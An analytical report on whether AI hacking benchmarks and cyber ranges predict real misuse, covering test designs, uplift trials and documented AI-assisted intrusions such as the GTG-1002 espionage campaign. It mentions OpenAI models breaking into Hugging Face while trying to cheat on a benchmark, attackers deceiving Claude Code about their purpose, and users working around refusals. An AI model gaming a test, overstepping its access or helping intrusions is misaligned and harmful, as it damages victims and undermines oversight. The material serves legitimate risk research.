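# Cyber misuse as a test of whether AI capability benchmarks track real-world harm

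## What is being compared, and what counts as tracking harm

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks cover skills that criminals or terrorists would want, such as finding flaws in software or working out why a virology experiment failed. When a model scores highly on one of these, forecasters and AI developers tend to conclude that harm has become more likely. Computer crime is one of the few fields where anyone can check that conclusion, because it has both benchmark scores and real attacks in which criminals and states have used AI.

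### Forecasting an event that may never happen

Biological attacks have been very rare, as Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, so someone forecasting whether AI will enable one may wait decades to learn whether the forecast was any good. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, thirteen forecasters gave a median answer of August 2052 to *When will a biological attack against crops or livestock*, which covers an attack causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even an actual outbreak might not settle the question, because forensic findings on the cause may be inconclusive, as the rules for RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* acknowledge.

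Forecasters therefore turn to proxy questions, which resolve on something measurable in place of the harm of interest. Often this is a benchmark milestone, such as a model reaching a stated score or completing a task on a fixed test by a given date. For example, in the survey for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

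Most participants expected no model to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, so their error came to light quickly. The fivefold rise in risk remains unchecked, and it is harder to check. If the risk held steady for ten years, the chance of no such epidemic in that time would be 97% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher one. A decade without an epidemic is therefore likely either way, and would do very little to show which figure was correct.

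There is some reason to worry about the unchecked part. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and experts to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The models helped less than most respondents had expected. Experts therefore overestimated practical help in this survey, although they had underestimated a test score in the other.

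Safety policies rest on the same assumption. Several AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards, and they rely largely on tests to decide whether a model has reached one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls capability assessments an "imperfect proxy" for risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws a sharper distinction, describing a capability as a source of risk and the amount of harm that results as dependent on the attackers and their targets' weaknesses.

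### Why computer attacks allow a check

Cyberattacks are common, and Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage a year. Many attacks leave traces. Victims file complaints, security firms analyze malicious code, and AI companies keep usage records, which log what users asked for and what the model did. By February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were actively using AI. In one 2025 intrusion it describes, the model carried out most of the operation, according to the AI's developer. Such a case is a misuse incident, meaning a real malicious operation, rather than a test or an accident, in which AI use is documented.

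The tests also resemble the attacks. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the model must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. This may require an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. Real intruders need exploits too, and the most prized ones use a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix when someone finds or uses it. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network in which a model can safely attempt a whole attack. The model may have to move from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement.

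Biology tests do not match the real task this closely. Bengio and colleagues explain that treaties and national security law restrict what researchers may test, so researchers often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. They then have to show that skill at the stand-in predicts skill at the dangerous task. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest as a minimum standard that results on the stand-in should account for more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks outside the original data. Cyber tests are also simplifications, but they are closer to the real task, because a model that breaks into a practice machine issues the same kinds of command as one that breaks into a hospital's computer.

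Jackson and colleagues count cyber among the best-grounded areas of catastrophic AI risk, but they still find severe problems with the data. Public lists of software flaws typically omit any part that AI played, and damage estimates differ widely between sources. As attackers come to use AI routinely, attacks made without it become harder to find for comparison. A rise in the number of recorded attacks may also reflect better detection. Cyber data therefore allow only a partial check on whether benchmarks track harm, though biology currently has nothing comparable.

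### The path from ability to harm

Between a high score and a damaged company lie several steps. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a chain that runs from development through diffusion, use and initial harm to final impact. For a cyberattack, this means:

1. A developer builds a capable model.
2. Attackers gain access to it.
3. An attacker adopts it for an operation.
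4. The attack succeeds.
5. The victim, or somebody else, suffers damage.

Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular victim. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write the messages, gets into an arms manufacturer's systems, and sells stolen files to a foreign state. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise the messages, or plant false documents so that the stolen files are worth less. Each of these measures reduces the harm without changing the model's benchmark score.

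A benchmark sits near the start of this chain. Risk assessment traditionally requires an identified hazard and estimates of its frequency and consequences. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a benchmark identifies the hazard but provides only part of the frequency estimate, since a model's ability is just one influence on whether attackers use it. Attackers take up a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, reduces the training they need, or gets past defences. They may not use an impressive skill that does none of these things.

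Murray and colleagues turn the chain into arithmetic. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from a success. Combining the first two terms gives the formula for expected harm:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

Probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the success rate of one stage of the attack

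To see how the terms interact, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each attempt has five stages with a 60% chance of success per stage, and each successful attempt costs the victim $100,000. The chance of completing all five stages is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, so expected harm is about $7.8 million a year. If AI raises the success rate of every stage to 80%, the chance of completing all five becomes 33% and expected harm rises to $33 million. If AI raises only one stage to 100%, expected harm rises to $13 million. If AI improves no stage but lets the same people make ten times as many attempts, expected harm rises to $78 million. This last change increases harm the most, but a test of hacking skill could miss it completely.

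Researchers use "uplift" to mean the gain in success or speed that a person gets from an AI model over the tools already available. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. In the example above, raising all five stages to 80% gives a ratio of 4.2. If a person could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the person has gained a dangerous new ability. The comparison group must have web search and other ordinary tools, or the ratio will include gains that those tools would have provided anyway.

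Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the exact chance of success only if each p is the chance of passing that stage given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. Most current risk models treat the stages as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, because a model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. The error can be large. If half the attackers succeed at each of five stages 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average success rate per stage is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 7.8%. The true share of attempts that get through all five stages is 30%, nearly four times as high, and almost all of those attempts come from the stronger half.

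The values also change over time. Defenders patch systems and attackers change targets, so estimates from one year may be wrong the next. The formula is best used to locate disagreements. Righetti uses the same structure for biology, with six terms: how many people of a given type exist, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Someone who thinks his result is too high can say which of the six estimates they dispute.

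### Four tests of tracking

The claim that benchmarks "track" harm can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for another. Four tests distinguish these meanings.

*Order* requires only that the milestone come before the misuse. It is the easiest test to pass, and the easiest to pass by accident, because anyone who chooses the milestone afterwards can pick an undemanding one that models reached years ago, which will precede nearly any misuse. The test is informative only if the milestone and the misuse involve the same skill at a similar level, and preferably if someone paired them in advance.

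*Lead time* is the interval from a benchmark milestone to the first documented misuse of the matching kind. It is negative if the misuse came first. For planning, the spread of lead times matters more than the average. If three skills had lead times of seven, eight and nine months, a defender who saw a new milestone could reasonably prepare for misuse in about eight months. If the lead times were minus two, six and twenty months, the average would still be eight, but it would be useless to her. Slow investigations can also make lead times look longer than they were, because the first documented misuse may come well after the first actual one.

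*Ranking* compares models, or skills, with one another rather than over time. If benchmarks track harm, models with higher scores should see more misuse, and attackers should rely on models for the skills at which models do best. But the strongest models may be expensive or closely monitored, while a weaker one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download can run on an attacker's own machine, outside any provider's usage records. If misuse doesn't follow the ranking of models by score, prices and safeguards may be the reason more than any fault in the benchmark.

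The hardest test is *size*, which requires a given rise in score to go with a predictable rise in harm. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a step towards this: a regression that estimates uplift from benchmark scores, so that each minor model update would not need a new trial with human subjects. Even a good regression would cover only part of the formula, because it would leave out the number of attempts and the damage from each. Also, once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, the score can hardly rise further, even though harm could keep increasing.

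A benchmark may pass some of these tests and fail others. One that passes on order and lead time can give early warning even if its points have no fixed relation to dollars of damage. Ranking is more useful to a defender deciding which skill to guard against first. Only passing on size would justify converting a score into a damage estimate or setting a capability threshold at a chosen level of expected harm.

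### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a milestone that is not followed by the expected misuse. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks in a test on attacking water-treatment equipment, and forecasters predict attacks on waterworks within two years, but none occur. Criminals had considered the idea and gone back to stealing passwords, which pays better. The model had the skill, but the forecast failed because criminals did not adopt it.

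A miss is the opposite case, in which misuse occurs without a preceding benchmark milestone. Suppose the leading benchmark measures the discovery of zero-days and models do badly on it. Meanwhile, a gang uses an ordinary chatbot to sort through stolen files, pick out the embarrassing ones and write blackmail letters in twelve languages. Losses rise while benchmark scores stay low, because the benchmark wasn't designed to cover that work.

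Whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm depends on the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that it is worse for catastrophic misuse, and they want uplift trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. The difference looks smaller for cyber misuse, because people who repair software need many of the same skills as people who attack it. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly strict blocks on cyber requests can hamper defenders.

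Phishing shows why it is also hard to decide that an alarm was false. Language models could write convincing fraudulent emails by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no matching surge in phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, and an industry group's count fell sharply that spring after a provider of free web addresses closed, then held roughly steady. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing the emails had probably never been the bottleneck, but allowed that criminals might be slow to adopt the tool. Bengio and colleagues later cited reports of a sharp increase in phishing and similar fraud in 2024, and judged it very likely that AI had contributed. The alarm that looked false after one year may have been early, so anyone counting false alarms has to state how long they waited.

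There are two other reasons a milestone may have no recorded incident after it. Attackers may have used the model without anyone noticing, or a developer may have seen the milestone, tightened its safeguards and stopped the misuse that would otherwise have followed. In the second case, the milestone was a useful warning even though no incident was recorded after it.

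## Controlled tests of hacking ability

The simplest cyber tests are quizzes about security, and models do well on them. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 87% of the questions in one large quiz correctly but solved only 28% of a set of practical hacking exercises. A model's knowledge of attacks is therefore a poor guide to whether it can carry them out. The more useful tests require actual hacking, in settings that range from small puzzles to simulated company networks.

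### Capture-the-flag tasks

The practical exercises came from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that many AI companies now use to test their models. The tasks come from four professional-level competitions held from 2022 to 2024 and cover cryptography, website security, forensics, exploiting software flaws, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

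For each task, the model receives a short description of the goal, some starter files and access to a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. Some tasks also include a server that the model can reach only over the network. A program called a scaffold connects the model to the machine. It shows the model the task and the results of its last three commands. The model replies with a plan and one command, which the scaffold runs. In the original experiments, this cycle could repeat up to 15 times.

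One task, from a Hong Kong competition, involves a website that asks for a password and then for one-time codes. The starter files include the site's source code, and one file shows that the username and password are both "admin". Another file has a flaw in how it checks the one-time codes, so the site accepts "true" in place of a correct code. The starter files contain only a dummy flag, so the model must find both mistakes, use them to log in to the live site and copy the real flag from there.

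A model's score is the percentage of tasks on which it finds the correct flag. To see how far models got on tasks they failed, Zhang and colleagues also broke the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password. When guided by the five questions for the website task, GPT-4o answered four correctly, including the one that asked for the flag.

The difficulty of each task is measured by its "first solve time", which is how long the first team to solve it took in the original human competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, and they predicted the models' results well. Of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model, but without the guiding questions no model solved a task with a longer first solve time.

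In the 2024 experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), and the weakest model solved two. A year later, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested newer models on 35 of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that by the last quarter of 2025 the company had concluded that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated", meaning that the leading systems solve nearly all of the tasks. Armadin sells AI hacking services, so Slater has an interest in the claim, but other evidence supports it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own capture-the-flag tasks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level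 tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on them 73% of the time.

Differences in set-up partly explain why one team measured 46% in the same year that another called such tests saturated. Slater's company gave its agents extra training and drew on human expertise, while Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran general-purpose models in their own scaffold.

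GPT-4o's score on the same 40 Cybench tasks varied with the scaffold. Taking the best of three attempts, Zhang and colleagues measured 17.5% with their standard scaffold, 15% with web search added, 12.5% without the prompts to reflect and plan, and 10% with a more flexible command line. That command line raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20%, twice GPT-4o's, although the two models had tied under the standard scaffold. Some of this is luck, since the gap between 10% and 17.5% is only three tasks. Still, a proxy question about when a model will reach 50% on Cybench has no clear answer unless it also specifies the scaffold, the number of attempts and the list of tasks.

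### Flaws in real software

Competition tasks contain a deliberately planted flaw, usually in a small program. Real programs can run to millions of lines and may contain nothing useful to an attacker. Several newer benchmarks therefore use flaws from real software.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In each task, a model had to find a flaw, exploit it after reading a description, or repair it. In one system, a platform for AI developers called Lunary, any user could delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it. To get credit for an exploit, a model had to write an attack that worked on the flawed version and failed on the repaired one, which showed that the attack used that flaw.

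With up to three attempts, the best agents found 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and repaired 90%. Finding a flaw was thus much harder than exploiting one that had already been described. The difference matters when matching a benchmark milestone to misuse, because many criminals attack published flaws that victims have been slow to fix. In 2025, a low score on finding new flaws would have understated the risk to those victims, because a model could already exploit about two-thirds of the described ones.

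*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. It succeeds only if the input crashes the old program but not the repaired one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. The best models at publication solved about 20% of the tasks. The set-up again made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 7.7% without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and 22.0% with it.

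A crash is only the start of an attack, so a high CyberGym score would not show that a model could break in. Some inputs also triggered flaws that nobody had known about, and with a further search of open-source projects the researchers found 34 zero-days, which they reported to the projects' maintainers. In June 2026, Shi, Rheem and colleagues published *CyberGym-E2E*, a follow-up with 920 flaws in which the model has to find a flaw, trigger it and then repair it.

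*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, which is where CyberGym stops, and asks it to turn this into a working exploit that runs the attacker's code. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs (520), the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript (185) and the core of the Linux operating system (193). Each target contains a hidden flag that the model can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. A separate AI agent then reviews how the model got the flag, because the model could have used an easier flaw or copied a published exploit.

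The following results are for a two-hour limit per task. The last column, which is not in the study, is the average cost of a task multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of working exploits, so it includes the money spent on failures.

| Model | Working exploits | Share of 898 tasks | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% | about $260 |
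| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% | about $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% | about $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% | about $670 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% | about $440 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% | about $1,430 |

Mythos Preview produced ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 cost more per task than GPT-5.4 but less per success, and a criminal who pays for each attempt would care more about the cost per success. The ranking also depends on the target. On the Linux core, GPT-5.5 produced 22 exploits and Mythos Preview produced 12.

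These figures overstate the models' ability in some ways. The researchers had switched off standard defences, such as placing programs at random locations in memory so that an attacker can't predict where code and data will be. With the defences on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero. The models' own safeguards were also off, so an ordinary customer asking for the same help might be refused. On the other hand, a real attacker could spend longer than the two hours allowed in the tests.

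### Measuring ability by the length of the task

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 20% on a hard test may show more skill than 80% on an easy one. AISI therefore also reports a cyber time horizon, the length of task a model completes with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes an expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon was 16 minutes. AISI expected it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resembled the tasks in the test.

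The test consists of self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It then used each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. This limit is low, so the time horizons understate what models could do with more tokens.

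AISI fits an exponential curve to the best model at each date:

Horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time in months

AISI estimated the doubling time, d, at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes under the November estimate and 94 minutes under the February one. The February estimate did not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It was close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from tests of general software work by METR, a research non-profit.

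Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend implied. Growth from 16 minutes to eight hours would take just under five doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. The comparison is rough because another model may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 at the time, but a forecast based on the trend would still have been much too late.

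It is impossible to say how late, because the test did not have enough hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and without the token limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI was also unsure whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Simulated company networks

An intruder usually needs many skills in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges. In one, "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a simulated corporate network and must gain complete control of it, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

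AISI reported the first complete attacks in April 2026, when Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, which never finished. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on "Cooling Tower", a previously unsolved range involving industrial equipment. By July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network.

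Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for a model's true success rate is about 7% to 65% if it finishes 3 of 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% if it finishes 6. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance. The change from no complete attacks to several, along with the higher average number of steps, is better evidence of progress.

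The number of steps also helps explain why success can appear suddenly. If each of 32 steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. At 96% per step it succeeds 27% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 52% of the time. The real range is less simple, because a model can retry a failed step and some steps are harder than others. Still, a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. The average number of steps completed rises earlier than the rate of complete attacks, so it gives more warning of this change.

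The Last Ones is also easier than many real targets. AISI deliberately built in weaknesses, no defenders respond to the attack, and the network lacks many common security tools. A model is not penalized for setting off alarms that would alert a real security team. The model also starts inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

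AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a fictional company with three separate groups of Windows systems, one each for its offices, network managers and researchers, and automated protection against malicious software. The builders planted no route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model started with no password for the company's systems and had to recover the research group's stored administrator credential.

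AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These costs would hardly deter a criminal gang that had access to the models without their safeguards.

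That condition matters because AISI had switched the safeguards off. Help Net Security lists several other reasons for caution. No human or AI team was responding to the attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models an unintended head start by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now rely on cloud services.

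Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to revisit their defences and noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. But he also warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

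Evasion may be improving more slowly than the skills needed to succeed on ranges. In September 2026 the testing company Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the highest cyber level of its safety policy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in various targets, though it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Its evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that pattern holds, the success on Zero Energy is better evidence about unmonitored networks than about those with a good security team.

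### Combining the tests into one index

Each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty and a different set of models, which makes it hard to see a long trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this with a cyber version of its Capabilities Index. The general index uses item response theory, a method that educational researchers developed for comparing students who sat different exams. It treats each benchmark as an exam with its own difficulty:

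Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply its scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all published scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both of their tests.

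The cyber index tracks how well models develop exploits and use them to break into realistic systems. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark, Epoch AI used the index to assess whether the attack should have been a surprise. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend, and Epoch AI concluded that the models' ability to carry out such an attack was foreseeable, even if the details were not. It also cited separate evidence, including Irregular's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had discovered zero-days in widely used software.

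An index of this kind is useful for ranking models and spotting jumps in ability, but not for estimating damage. It also has the same limits as the tests it combines. If most of them leave out active defenders, the index will mostly reflect how models perform without active defenders.

Benchmarks also become worse at separating models as scores approach the maximum. With a slope of 1, a model's expected score rises from 50% to 88% when its ability goes from equal to the benchmark's difficulty to two units above it. Going from three units above to five raises the score only from 95% to 99%, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide. For the most capable models, the index therefore depends heavily on whichever tests are still hard.

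### People working with AI

All of these tests measure what a model does on its own. Many attackers would use a model as an assistant, and AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out how much that helps people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results.

A randomised controlled trial with 157 participants ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants had access to AI tools, and the other half were in control groups without them. The tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants varied in skill, so the researchers could compare uplift for novices with uplift for people who already had technical training.

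The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each covering an operation from beginning to end. The researchers recorded whether participants completed a chain, how far they got and how long they took.

AI access made little measurable difference to whether participants completed the chains. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. These effects were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those results show only that the help was not enough for these participants to finish.

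Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every stage. If that is right, AI might affect crime mainly by leading more people to attempt it. This would raise attempts per year in the formula for expected harm, even if the probability of success stayed low.

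Novices who completed a task were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some weaker participants finish slowly instead of failing, which would make the tools look less helpful than they were.

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helps amateurs. With about 78 people in each group and half of the control group succeeding, a trial needs a true difference of roughly 29 percentage points to have a 95% chance of a significant result, the level Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for catastrophic misuse. Comparisons within one skill level involve fewer people, so they are even less likely to detect a real difference. An 18-point gain among novices could be real and important, but a trial of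 this size could easily fail to confirm it.

Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-up requests. A criminal might learn to get around refusals or download a model that rarely refuses.

The trial also used models that were no longer the best by the time the results appeared, and it did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Together with the refusals, this explains much of the contrast between RAND's modest results and the striking ones from AISI's ranges, where newer models worked with their safeguards off. The human user may be another reason, since a novice who doesn't understand a model's advice can slow it down. The user's skill may matter less once a model can complete an attack alone, but RAND's trial could not test this because its models and tasks kept a person in charge of each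 step.

### What saturation does to a warning

A benchmark gives the most warning while scores are in the middle of its range, because forecasters can compare models and see progress before one reaches the dangerous level. Once the benchmark is saturated, a model that scores 99% could be only just good enough for the test or far beyond it. Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*, as quoted by Axios, warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

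A saturated benchmark can also exaggerate ability. ExploitBench measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a flaw it already knows about, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the test supplies the repaired program and debugging tools along with the flaw, and combines the results of five attempts. OpenAI also warned that the model might have seen some of the flaws in its training data. The model scored 39% on a version without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Forecasters who relied on the 100% score would have greatly overestimated how well the model handles unfamiliar flaws.

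Harder tests could help, but they are slow to make and may not stay hard for long. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with no intermediate score that could have served as a warning. Because the test is new, nobody can yet say how long misuse usually takes to follow success on it, whereas Cybench has scores going back to 2024.

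Tests that the best models have saturated are still somewhat useful for weaker models, especially open-weight ones, whose weights are free to download. Such tests can show when an open-weight model reaches the same level. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI cautions that this gap may not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, because those two broke the earlier trend.

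## Documented intrusions that used AI

Attackers outside the laboratory must get access to a model and deal with defenders, which most of the tests above left out. Few published cases have good evidence of both how the attacker used AI and what happened to the victim. An AI company can see in its usage records what an attacker asked its model to do, but it may not know what happened to the victim. Investigators working for the victim can see the damage, but they often have to infer from leftover code whether the attacker used AI.

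### An extortion campaign under human direction

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which lets the model write code, run commands and act on the results. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) lists the case in a catalogue of cyber incidents as involving one attacker, 17 target organisations and ransom demands above $500,000.

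The model helped steal data and analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand. A person directed the operation throughout, starting from remote-access connections that were already compromised. Anthropic's logs are good evidence that the attacker used AI, but weaker evidence of losses, since a victim may refuse to pay. None of the hacking benchmarks in the previous section tests whether a model can estimate what a victim can afford.

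Anthropic also reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills had sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI seems to have helped this novice a lot, whereas RAND's trial found little measurable benefit. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic selected a notable success and nobody knows how many other novices tried and failed.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

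In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation in which people did much less of the work. The company investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It had built a system around Claude Code that divided each operation into small jobs and gave them to several copies of the model. The copies mapped networks, found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. They also kept records so that work could resume days later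 or pass to another operator.

People chose the targets and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. They also had to give approval before the model attacked a target it had studied, used stolen passwords to reach more machines, or took data out of a network. In one example, finding and exploiting a flaw took the model one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. In another, copying and sorting a database took the model two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical, or hands-on, work.

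Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and said the group had gained access to major technology companies and government agencies. The confirmed damage is stolen information, including passwords, system settings and sensitive operational data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, so the eventual loss may be larger. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate the financial loss.

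If a handful means three to six, the group broke into 10 to 20% of its targets. That figure is hard to compare with a benchmark score because people selected the targets, and the bans may have stopped the group before it had seriously tried some of them.

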